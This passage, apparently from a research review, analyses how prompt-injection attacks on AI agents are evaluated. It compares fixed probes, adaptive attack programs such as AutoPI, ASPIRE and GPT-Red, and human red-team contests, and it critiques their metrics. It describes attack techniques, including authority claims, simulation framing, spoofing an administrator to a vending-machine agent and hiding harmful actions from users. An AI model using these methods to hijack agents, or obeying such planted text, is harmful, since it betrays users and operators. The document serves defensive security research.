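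The template had one attempt and the rewriting had 601, but sending the same template 601 times would have changed little. Qwen always produced the most likely next word in this test, so it gave nearly the same reply to the same text. The improvement must have come from new wording. It is less clear how much came from learning from the judge's feedback, because Damianakis and Psounis did not run 600 rewrites without it. A scanner with 600 different fixed prompts might have closed part of the gap.

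Adapting the attacks achieved very little against Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. The fixed template succeeded in four of 97 scenarios (4.1%), and up to 601 attempts per scenario raised that to six. The same Qwen model wrote the attacks on both targets, so a stronger attacker might have done better. Even so, a model trained to resist injections evidently doesn't have to fail as badly as most of those twelve defences did.

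### Why published probes go stale

Fixed probes become less useful as developers train models against them. SecurityWeek reports that Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on a large set of automatically generated prompt injections, teaching it to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's request.

When a fixed probe's success rate falls, the model may have become better at telling instructions from data, or it may only have learned to recognise that probe. The score is the same in both cases, so if 50 published prompts all stop working, a tester has to write new ones to find out why. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning their scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another.

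Training on a narrow set of attacks can make a model weaker elsewhere. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study that added machine-generated attacks, mostly built on two templates, to a model's training. The success rate of a family of attacks left out of the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that training early versions of a Claude model to recognise injections in tool outputs made them more likely to follow instructions in text a user had pasted, a weakness that a scanner checking only tool outputs would have missed while recording an improvement.

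Attack programs can also become less effective against newer models. VeriGrey, an adaptive program that rewrites its injections based on which tools an agent calls, succeeded 67.8% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, according to He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) in *ASPIRE*. Its success rate against the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash was at most 0.7%. The two tests defined success slightly differently, but that could hardly account for a drop this large.

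An adaptive attacker's successes turn into fixed probes as soon as somebody saves them and replays them. Damianakis and Psounis took one successful injection from each scenario that AutoPI had broken and sent it again, unchanged, to the same model behind three different defences. In the 351 scenarios that all the defences supported, 7.7% of the injections worked again with a defence called Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. Every one of those injections had worked on the unprotected model. The low rates may mean that the defences are strong, or only that AutoPI had no chance to adapt to them, and Damianakis and Psounis accordingly treat the figures as minimums. (The defences also reduced the agent's success at its ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.)

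### Wide and deep search in ASPIRE

An adaptive attacker still has to decide when to look for something new and when to work on what it has already found. ASPIRE, a program built by He and colleagues, most of them at Google, separates these two activities. It starts by listing the places where an outsider could plant text, the tools that read those places, and the tools that can change something, such as by sending an email or moving money. It then keeps a map of possible routes from planted text to harmful action, marking which have worked, which are blocked and which are untried.

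Two searchers, both run by language models, choose tests from this map. The wide searcher looks for harmful consequences that no test has yet produced. The deep searcher investigates the limits of a weakness that a test has confirmed. For example, it checks whether the same trick works from another entry point, or whether a different trick works from the same one. Its instructions forbid repeating a success just to raise the score.

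He and colleagues define a distinct vulnerability as a combination of the harmful consequence, the method of injection, and the place where the attacker planted the text. A combination counts if at least one test has succeeded with it. If an agent leaks the same file because of a calendar entry and because of an email, that makes two vulnerabilities. Ten successful attacks with the same consequence, method and place count as one. Fixed rules must confirm that the harm occurred, and the record of the run must link the harm to the planted text.

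The wide searcher alone found 81 distinct vulnerabilities and succeeded in 40.0% of its tests, while the deep searcher alone found 24 and succeeded in 45.5%. Together they found 96, with a success rate of 52.4%. A tester who looked only at success rates would prefer deep search, even though deep search found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities as wide search. As a rough illustration, if each searcher had run 400 tests, about half of the wide searcher's 160 successes would have exposed a new vulnerability, compared with only about one in eight of the deep searcher's 182.

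The deep searcher was also at a disadvantage in this comparison. When it worked alone, it received no new discoveries and could use only the candidates from the initial analysis. Its 24 findings are therefore weak evidence of how a deep search would perform if it started from good leads.

The joint run may have had twice as many tests as either searcher alone, because each searcher proposes up to eight tests in each of eight rounds. He and colleagues don't say whether they corrected for this. If they didn't, the joint total of 96 vulnerabilities is unremarkable, because running the two searchers separately and combining their results would give between 81 and 105, depending on how many both found.

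The success rate is better evidence that the two searchers help each other, because combining the results of separate runs could only give a rate between 40.0% and 45.5%. But ASPIRE also has a memory of lessons from earlier runs, and without it the joint system's success rate on AgentDojo was 45.0%. He and colleagues don't say whether the single searchers had this memory. If the single searchers didn't have it, the joint system had no advantage in success rate either. The comparison is convincing evidence that wide search finds more kinds of weakness than deep search without leads, but weaker evidence that combining them helps.

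The 52.4% rate is for AgentDojo alone. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with shopping, GitHub and household tasks, the joint system succeeded 37.8% of the time. The 96 vulnerabilities appear to come from both benchmarks, so dividing 96 by 52.4% wouldn't give the number of tests.

The 96 distinct vulnerabilities may not need 96 separate repairs. In a banking example from ASPIRE's results, four of the confirmed combinations misuse the tool for sending money, and three of those start from the same invoice file. They count separately because the method differs, or because one consequence is labelled a fraudulent invoice payment and another an unauthorised transfer. Asking the user to confirm each payment might stop all four. This way of counting also affects ASPIRE's reported cost of $0.23 to $2.00 per vulnerability, since broader labels would produce fewer vulnerabilities at a higher cost each.

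### Depth in the wrong place

He and colleagues also ran two published programs, VeriGrey and AgentXploit, and a general-purpose attacking agent against Gemini 3.7 Flash. None succeeded in more than 0.7% of tests. The published programs take a fixed user request and a fixed harmful goal and keep improving the planted text. He and colleagues conclude that refining text within fixed scenarios is no longer enough against current agents. If no wording of a planted note will get the agent to make a payment while it is summarising an article, refining the note won't help.

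ASPIRE had another advantage, however, because it wrote the user's request as well as the planted text. In one of its successful attacks, the user asks the agent to check the Slack channels for pending staff records and complete the remaining tasks. The planted text is a record for a new employee with an invitation pending, and the agent invites the stranger. The request practically asks the agent to act on whatever it finds. A real attacker can plant the record but usually can't choose what the user asks.

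ASPIRE's success rate of about 50% therefore applies to tests in which ASPIRE chose the goal, the hiding place and the user's request. It doesn't estimate how often an outsider would succeed. It is still useful to a developer, who can't control what users ask and needs to know which ordinary-sounding requests are dangerous. Measuring how much of ASPIRE's success came from its better search would have required giving the older programs the same freedom.

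Without its map of routes, ASPIRE succeeded in 0.0% of tests in all seven domains. Removing the two specialised searchers but keeping the map lowered the success rate on AgentDojo only from 52.4% to 34.7%. He et al. take the zero success rate without the map to mean that language models can't find valid attack routes by themselves. It may also mean that many of the planted texts never reached the agent, in which case the tests didn't measure its resistance.

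The AutoPI results suggest that the conclusion about fixed scenarios is too general. AutoPI kept AgentDojo's user requests and goals and changed only the planted text, yet it broke most scenarios on Qwen and almost none on Haiku. Whether a deep search within a fixed scenario works seems to depend mainly on the target, and a tester can't tell in advance whether it will work on a given one.

### The same number of attempts, spent two ways

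AutoPI allows a cleaner comparison of breadth and depth than ASPIRE because Damianakis and Psounis used it for both broad and deep searches, with the same scenarios and attacking model. For breadth, it relies on PIAtlas, their earlier taxonomy, which sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. For example, an attacker with the same harmful goal can disguise where the text comes from, make it hard for a filter to read, or apply social pressure. The taxonomy has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

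In its wide mode, AutoPI tries the ready-made template, writes one short injection for each of the taxonomy's 132 sub-techniques, and then rewrites each failed injection up to three times. This takes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario. In its deep mode, it keeps rewriting the template without using the taxonomy. Both modes stop at the first success in a scenario.

Damianakis and Psounis define coverage as the share of the taxonomy's classes, techniques or sub-techniques that produced at least one successful injection. This is stricter than counting attempts. AutoPI attempts all 132 sub-techniques by design, but 54 of them never appeared in a successful injection on Qwen.

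After 529 attempts per scenario, the deep mode had broken 67.0% of scenarios and the wide mode 42.9%. The wide mode's successes covered more techniques, 31 compared with 20. By the hundredth attempt, the deep mode had found all 20 of its techniques, while the wide mode had found 24 and continued to find more. Of the deep mode's successes, 99% kept at least one technique from the original template.

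The deep mode alone broke about 647 scenarios with its full 601 attempts, and the wide mode added only about 23 more, for a total of 670. Testers would therefore have learned little from the extra run about how many scenarios an attacker could break. The run would have been much more useful to developers who wanted varied training examples, because the wide mode's successes included techniques, such as fictional framing and a change of language, that the deep search from the template seldom or never used.

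The deep mode depended on a good starting point. AgentDojo's creators wrote the template for their own scenarios, so it gave the search the kind of prior knowledge that justified concentrating attempts in the earlier allocation example. On a second benchmark, IPI Arena, the same template broke none of 41 scenarios. Rewriting the template then broke 12, compared with 14 for the wide mode with the same number of attempts. The difference of two scenarios could be chance, but the deep mode no longer had a lead.

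Damianakis and Psounis also compared AutoPI with three other adaptive attackers. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the test, and Climbing the Hill trains its attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success. AutoDojo, like AutoPI, needs no training. One attempt by PIMiner takes about 24 times as much computing as one by AutoPI, so for a fair comparison Damianakis and Psounis gave the attackers equal computing rather than equal numbers of attempts. Each got the amount that AutoPI's wide mode used on the whole benchmark, about 51 hours on one graphics processor.

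| Attacker on Qwen3.6-35B | Attempts per scenario within the shared budget | Scenarios broken | Techniques covered, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, wide, without rewriting | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
| AutoPI, wide, with rewriting | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, deep | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |

AutoDojo is missing from the table because it can't run the office scenarios, which are the hardest and make up more than half of the benchmark. On the other scenarios, it broke at most 62.2% within the shared budget, compared with 86.9% for AutoPI's deep mode. The coverage figures for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from larger runs of 100 attempts per scenario. In those runs, PIMiner broke 65.4% of scenarios and Climbing the Hill broke 87.4%, so two or three times as many attempts made only a modest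 difference.

Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of scenarios on its first attempt, almost exactly as many as AutoPI's wide mode broke with up to 529 attempts. Its training had already taught it which injections tend to work, so it did much of its searching before the test began. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that this training took at least 78 processor-hours, which they spread over all the attempts the attacker made on both benchmarks. If they had counted all 78 hours towards AgentDojo, the 51-hour budget would have run out before the first attempt. Training such an attacker may not be worthwhile for a company that tests one product once, but a company that tests a new model every month can reuse it.

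None of these differences holds on Haiku 5.5, where PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each broke five scenarios and AutoPI broke six. The paper's abstract reports AutoPI's success rate on this model as 20% to 50% higher than the other adaptive attackers' rates. The 20% is one extra scenario, and the 50% is six scenarios against AutoDojo's four on the subset that AutoDojo can run. These numbers are too small to establish which attacker is best against a resistant model.

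### When one list guides the search and scores it

AutoPI's coverage result risks being circular, because the same taxonomy is used to guide what the program tries and to score the variety of its successes. Suppose a taxonomy lists ten techniques, and a program works through the list and succeeds with all ten. A second program succeeds with fifteen techniques, but only six are on the list. The first program scores ten and the second scores six, even though the second found more ways to break the target.

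To reduce this risk, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label the techniques in each successful injection, rather than assuming it used the one AutoPI had intended. The model labelled each text three times without being told which program had written it, and a technique counted only if at least two of the three labellings included it. The labels often differed from what AutoPI had intended. On AgentDojo, 73% of the wide mode's labelled successes carried the sub-technique that AutoPI had asked for.

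Another comparison used equal numbers of successes, since a program with more successes has more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's wide mode covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI had led PIMiner by 31 to 22 in the headline figures, so most of the lead disappeared. The lead was larger, at 26.0 to 20.8, among scenarios that the fixed template had not already broken.

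For their last check, Damianakis and Psounis compared the injections using embedding models instead of a taxonomy. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how much the texts differ in meaning. Before comparing the injections, they replaced the attacker's goal in each one with a placeholder so that only the way of asking would count. With one embedding model, the average distance was 0.47 for AutoPI's wide mode and 0.45 for PIMiner, but with another, PIMiner had the higher average. Among the scenarios that the template had not broken, AutoPI had the higher average with both models.

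These checks make it fairly credible that AutoPI's wide mode produces more varied attacks than Climbing the Hill or AutoDojo. Its advantage over PIMiner is less certain. Claude's safety filter also blocked some of the labelling, which removed 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of Climbing the Hill's from the count and may have lowered their technique counts by one or two.

Even with blind labelling, the labeller could choose only techniques in the taxonomy, so it couldn't credit new ones. The embedding distances partly cover this gap, but they don't distinguish a new technique from an unusual style. Scoring the attacks with someone else's taxonomy would be a stronger test, but Damianakis and Psounis haven't run AutoPI with any other taxonomy.

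### Wide across techniques, shallow within each

A technique can count as covered even if the attacker has hardly explored it. AutoPI's wide mode gives each sub-technique at most four attempts per scenario, which adds up to nearly 3,800 over the whole benchmark. If a sub-technique worked once in every 1,000 attempts and the search never stopped early, it would have about a 98% chance of succeeding somewhere and being marked as covered, but only a 0.4% chance of succeeding in any particular scenario. A developer whose product resembles one of the scenarios would learn almost nothing about the sub-technique from the four attempts made there.

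Google's test of Gemini 3.8 Flash suggests that a general search can leave much unexplored. The model withstood 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios when the attacker was a generalist, but in only 36% when the attacker was a specialist confined to one technique, according to figures that Damianakis and Psounis take from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

One explanation is that the general attacker divided its attempts among too many techniques. If 150 attempts were spread evenly over the 34 techniques in PIAtlas, each would get about four. Feng and colleagues' formula for repeated attempts gives a rough estimate of the effect. The specialist left 36% unbroken after 150 attempts. With α = 0.4, as in the earlier example, it would have left 60% unbroken after about 42. On that assumption, the general attacker did no better than the specialist would have done with 42 attempts.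 The α of 0.4 is only illustrative, and a different value would change the 42.

The specialist may also have had better instructions. Someone who sets up an attacker for a single technique can describe it in detail and give good examples, while a general attacker may get only a vague description of it. In that case, better guidance would help the general attacker more than extra attempts would. Google's two figures can't separate these explanations, but either one is a reason to follow a broad search with separate, longer runs on the most promising techniques. A team that had run only the general attacker would have reported 60% and seen no sign of the 36% in its results.

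A general attacker can also narrow its search to two or three techniques without being told to, because an attacker rewarded for each success tends to return to what worked last time. In Climbing the Hill, more than 99% of successful attacks used a claim of authority, and 95% argued that the agent had an obligation to comply. Damianakis and Psounis report a similar narrowing in OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, when it trained against a single defender.

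### Measuring variety

Success rates don't reveal this kind of narrowing, so researchers also measure how varied an attacker's successes are. Different measures can give opposite results. In an invented example, three searches each succeed 20 times, and there are five known techniques. The lopsided search succeeds 16 times with one technique and once with each of the others. The even search succeeds five times with each of four techniques and never with the fifth. The padded search uses only one technique but surrounds each attack with different irrelevant text.

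| Search | Successes for each technique | Distinct techniques | Normalised entropy | Simpson index | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Even | 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Padded | 20, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

Two attacks are assumed to be 0.1 apart if they use the same technique and 0.6 apart if they use different ones, except that the irrelevant text puts any two padded attacks 0.55 apart. The lopsided search ranks first by number of distinct techniques, the even search by entropy and the Simpson index, and the padded search by embedding distance.

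A count of distinct findings treats a technique that worked once the same as one that worked 16 times. In the lopsided search, four of the five findings each rest on a single success, so a detector error could have produced any of those four. The count also tends to rise with more successes and finer labels, as with ASPIRE's invoice payments.

Entropy measures how evenly the successes are spread. If p is the share of successes that belong to a technique and K is the number of techniques on the list, normalised entropy is

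−Σ p ln p / ln K.

The entropy score is 0 when all successes use one technique and 1 when they are spread evenly over every technique on the list. It depends heavily on K, the number of techniques listed. The even search scores 0.86 when the list includes the fifth technique, which it missed, and 1 when the list has only the four it found. The score also doesn't depend on the number of successes, so four successes with four different techniques score the same as 4,000 spread evenly over those four.

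The Simpson index is the chance that two successes, drawn at random with replacement, belong to different techniques:

1 − Σ p².

The Simpson index responds less to rare techniques than entropy does. If the even search found the missing technique once, its entropy would rise from 0.86 to 0.94, but its Simpson index only from 0.75 to 0.77. He and colleagues report both measures for this reason. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacking model, ASPIRE's consequences had an entropy of 0.90 and a Simpson index of 0.74. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 0.59 and 0.48, so the smaller model concentrated on fewer kinds of harm.

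These figures also show why a report should publish its list of categories. ASPIRE found 43 different consequences, but an entropy of 0.90 and a Simpson index of 0.74 can't both come from a single list of 43, because that Simpson index would limit the entropy to about 0.67. They would fit a list of about five broad types of harm, or an average over several shorter lists. An even spread over five broad types is a much weaker result than one over 43 specific consequences.

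Embedding distance doesn't require a list, so it can register differences that nobody has named. But Damianakis and Psounis note that an attacker can raise it without finding anything new, by changing capital letters or adding an irrelevant opening. It also depends on the embedding model, which determined whether AutoPI or PIMiner scored higher in their comparison.

Such changes don't affect technique coverage, because the technique stays the same, but an attacker can raise coverage by combining techniques in one message. On IPI Arena, each successful PIMiner injection had about five technique labels on average, while each successful AutoPI injection had fewer than two. Eight PIMiner successes therefore covered an average of 16.9 techniques, compared with 8.8 for eight AutoPI successes. When a message combines five techniques, the tester doesn't know whether all five were necessary or one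 was enough. Removing them one at a time would show this but require more attempts.

The choice of measure can change which defence looks best. When He and colleagues tested ASPIRE against three defences on AgentDojo, PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But MELON left fewer distinct vulnerabilities, 78 of the original 96 compared with 84 for PI-Guard. Part of this difference is probably chance, because the number of tools ASPIRE misused rose from 52 to 58 with the third defence, Spotlighting, and a defence is unlikely to have caused that. All six of ASPIRE's injection methods still worked against every defence, so counting methods would have shown no benefit from any of the three.

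## Human testers compared with automated attackers

Every attacker in those experiments was a program. AI companies also pay people to attack their models, and several studies have compared human and automated attackers. The results depend heavily on the year of the study and on what each side could do.

### When people broke what programs could not

In 2024, human testers clearly outperformed automated attackers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced testers from Scale AI with six attack programs against four defences, all built on the small model Llama 3 8B. Both used the same 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

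The testers used an ordinary chat interface and had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third took over if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. A jailbreak counted only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o accepted it. Each program attacked with a single message, though two could use the model's internals, which the testers could not see.

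| Defence | People | Best single program | All six programs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for Cygnet come from its developers' own tests, which may have used different settings. Even without those zeros, the results of automated attacks did not predict human results well. RR and LAT looked about equally strong against automated attacks, but people broke LAT far more often.

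Human testers had a large advantage in being able to hold a conversation. Of their successful jailbreaks, 91.6% took more than one message. If the other 8.4% were spread evenly over the defences, people succeeded with a single message on about 4% of requests against RR and 6% against LAT. The best automated attacker succeeded on 5.4% and 5.8%. This comparison is rough, since a tester who can hold a conversation has little reason to perfect one message, but it suggests that the conversation mattered more than human ingenuity. Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison.

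Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, which leads up to a harmful request over several messages, because its code was not yet public. PyRIT, Giskard and other scanners can now run attacks over several messages and adapt them to the target. The study is therefore no longer evidence that people beat programs in general, but it is still good evidence that a defence can stop nearly all attacks in one set and fail against most of those in another.

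### Scripts and typing on Crucible

A year later, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed Crucible, a public site of hacking challenges run by Dreadnode, which also makes one of the tools in the GreyZone test. In a typical challenge, the user tries to extract a secret from a model's instructions. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, most by typing and some with scripts. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used any automation, and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand.

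Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so script writers choosing easy challenges doesn't fully explain the gap. Mulla and colleagues conclude that scripts do best when a challenge calls for trying many variations, while people sometimes do better when it calls for a creative idea. In their examples, a script needed 614 attempts to extract a hidden price list from a database, and a person extracted a secret in 12 messages by turning the request into a guessing game.

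But two challenges that both put a model in front of a database had opposite results. On the first, half of the people using scripts succeeded, and nobody working by hand did. On the second, 41% succeeded by hand and 25% with scripts. Only about four people tried the first by hand, and about four used scripts on the second, so either result could be chance.

People were faster when they succeeded, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automation. Mulla and colleagues call this 5.2 times faster, although the two medians give a ratio of nearly eight. They acknowledge that selection explains part of the advantage. People have little reason to write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes, so they mostly use scripts on challenges where manual attempts have already failed.

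The number of attempts differed even more. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts for automation and 8.0 for manual work. They describe these as averages per session, but the figures add up to the site's total only if they are averages per user and challenge. If so, automation took 680 attempts for each solved challenge, compared with 17 for manual work. Eight attempts are a weak test of what a person can do, so persistence alone might explain automation's higher success rate.

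Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so a visitor who typed three messages and left counts as a manual failure. Users also chose their own method, and those who can write a script are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. Measuring what automation adds would require randomly assigning users to a method.

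Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human ideas with automated execution. In their data, users who mixed manual and automated attempts solved 63.1% of challenges, compared with 76.9% for users who only automated. This comparison doesn't support the recommendation, but it doesn't show that mixing is worse either, because many of the mixed cases may be hard challenges on which a user failed by hand and then wrote a script.

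### A contest with 464 attackers

Prize money gives people a reason to persist. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with several AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. In it, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents built on 13 models. The 41 scenarios included a shopping assistant that reads product reviews and a coding agent that works on someone else's files.

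The attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. To count as a success, the text usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep it from mentioning this in its reply to the user. Contestants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, contestants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and they broke Gemini in all 37. Successes continued at a roughly constant rate as attempts accumulated. The contest evidently ended before contestants had run out of ways to succeed, so the number of scenarios they broke is a minimum.

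Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Opus worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an openly available model, never worked on Opus and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. A few dozen attacks that beat a strong model would therefore make a better set of fixed probes for a scanner than hundreds that beat a weak one.

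The top 50 users accounted for about 88% of the activity in the contest. The most widely successful family of attacks consisted of 63 nearly identical texts that presented the situation as a simulation. It worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 texts came from one person, so the contest might have missed this family if that person hadn't taken part.

### GPT-Red's 84% and the people's 13%

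OpenAI's GPT-Red is a model trained to attack other models. It trained against defenders that were learning to resist it, and each side earned rewards for succeeding. This took about as much computing as the same stage of training for one of OpenAI's recent production models. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-Red had succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a replica of the contest, compared with 13% for people. The target was GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025.

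The 13% cannot be the share of scenarios that people broke. The contest's published collection contains 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any one scenario, so people broke at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about a third. The 13% is also unlikely to be their success rate per attempt, because no model in the contest had a rate above 8.5%.

OpenAI's technical paper calls the figure an average attack success rate. It describes how OpenAI took test cases containing a human-written attack, removed the attack and had GPT-Red write a new one. The most likely reading is that OpenAI ran saved human attacks on GPT-5.1 and 13% of them worked. If so, the comparison was between a live attacker and a fixed set of human attacks. Some of those human attacks may have been written for other models, although the announcement describes both sides as attacking GPT-5.1.

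The two sides also had different opportunities to practise. GPT-Red could test draft attacks on GPT-5.1 and submit only the best one. Contestants could also try an attack before submitting it, but they divided their time among 13 models whose names were hidden. GPT-5.1 was added only for the second main round and received fewer attempts than the other models.

An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote one attack without testing it did about as well as people. Its success rate was much higher when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red's specialised training raised the rate further. A fair comparison would give people the same number of trials on GPT-5.1. OpenAI doesn't report how long GPT-Red took, so the time spent can't be compared.

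GPT-Red probably had better information as well. In its usual setup, after each trial it has access to everything the target did, feedback from judges, and often the probability the target gave to each word. Contestants saw the agent's response. GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's own models up to GPT-5.5, while contestants didn't know whose model they were attacking.

The standard for success may have differed too. Contestants usually had to hide the harmful action, and on strong models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that caused the action also hid it. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-Red had to do the same. If it didn't, dropping the requirement for people would have given them two to four times as many successes. Similarly, human contestants in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) had to get the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's,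 while the automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's.

GPT-Red is probably the stronger attacker on this kind of task, since 84% is a high rate on scenarios it had not trained on. But the gap between 84% and 13% reflects practice, information and possibly an easier standard as well as skill. OpenAI notes that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

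Another OpenAI experiment gives cleaner evidence of what depth adds. With the same number of queries, the same attacking model either made independent attempts or received the result of each attempt before writing the next. Receiving the results led to more successes, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. The AutoPI experiments could not separate this effect from that of trying more wordings.

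### The vending machine

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a real vending machine in its office. The machine's agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to the 50-cent minimum, to have the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It practised on a close simulation, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three goals by inventing details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

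This is a stronger test than a benchmark because the attack had to work on a system in daily use. But it covers only one system and three goals, and OpenAI reports no attempts by people or by a scanner for comparison. An outside attacker would rarely have such a good simulation, but a product's owner often does. For the owner, the test shows the advantage of fitting an attack to the system, since a fixed probe written for general chatbots would not refer to this machine's prices, stock or administrators.

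Specialised training mattered most on difficult targets. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and ten scenarios in which the goal was to steal data from a coding agent. The two models made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

### Where a trained attacker is narrow

GPT-Red is weak at attacks that take several exchanges and has limited ability to attack with instructions hidden in images, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that human testers would continue to cover both. A likely reason, given in the technical paper, is that GPT-Red has had less training on these attacks and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. These attacks are already part of its training, so the weakness may not last.

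The contest gave the attacker one piece of text and the agent one turn to respond, so the 84% doesn't measure this weakness. The contest left out the long conversations in which people had their clearest advantage in 2024. Nobody has yet published a comparison of GPT-Red and people on such conversations.

Training can also narrow an attacker's methods. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. The GPT-Red project had the same problem in early experiments with a single defender.

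OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders, including some strong against different kinds of attack. A trick that beats one defender may fail on the next, so the attacker has to look for each one's weakness. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks that beat one didn't always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker was adapting its methods. For the finished GPT-Red, however, OpenAI's evidence of variety comes from reading the attacks. OpenAI doesn't report a count of techniques or any of the other measures that AutoPI and ASPIRE's developers used.

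It is also hard to tell whether a trained attacker has found something new. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a class of attack in which planted text imitates the target's own reasoning. OpenAI says the attack was new at the time but doesn't give the date of the discovery. Contestants were already using this strategy in late 2025, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red may well have found it independently, but a company that studied the contest's attacks would also have found it.

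### What both add to a sweep of fixed probes

Human testers and trained attackers both keep pursuing a goal after repeated failures, unlike a list of prompts written in advance. For example, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, withstood all the human attacks from the 2025 contest when OpenAI replayed them, so a scanner containing those attacks would have found no failures. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks, still succeeded in a little under 4% of attempts against the model in the same kind of scenario.

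Even the 4% may be too favourable, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 withstood only 50% to 89% of attacks in tests that used strong attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of its training. An attacker used to train a model is no longer an independent test of that model. People who had no part in the training can provide an independent test, as can another company's attack program.

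CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* similarly argues that human contests show what dedicated attackers can find when models already resist known static attacks. Gray Swan has repeated its contest for this reason, with five more rounds between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

People can also notice failures that nobody asked them to look for. People at OpenAI choose the kinds of goal that GPT-Red receives and the kinds of place where it can put its attack. The testers in the Scale AI study also had a fixed goal, but they reported other problems along the way. RR, the defence that people found hardest to break, produced gibberish when certain words came up, even in answer to a harmless question about what doctors do. A jailbreak detector would classify that gibberish as a successful defence. One tester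 wrote that the defences were "all TOO safe" and that they would look for another product.

Judging context is harder to automate when the rules are unclear. In its 2024 account, OpenAI describes recruiting outside experts in the sciences, regional politics and languages, who could change the priorities its own staff had set. Some of their findings fell under no existing policy, and OpenAI then had to decide whether to write a new one. A scanner can't report such a finding as a failure until people have settled the rule, but it can then test every later version of the model against it.

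People are also often better at judging how serious a failure is. In the Scale AI study, GPT-4o flagged 464 of the programs' replies as harmful, but human reviewers rejected many of them because they answered only part of the request or were harmful but unrelated to it. But a person without the right knowledge may judge no better than a model. The study's testers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to extract biosecurity knowledge from a model within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit for that part of the study. OpenAI expects that judging a model's output will require more knowledge as models improve.

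Skilled human testers are becoming harder to find. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports the chief executive's view that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company's October 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the 2025 amount, and the company now runs beginners' challenges to train new testers. Automation could worsen the shortage if it takes over the simpler work that people learn from. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for tools that support testers and help them build expertise instead of replacing them.

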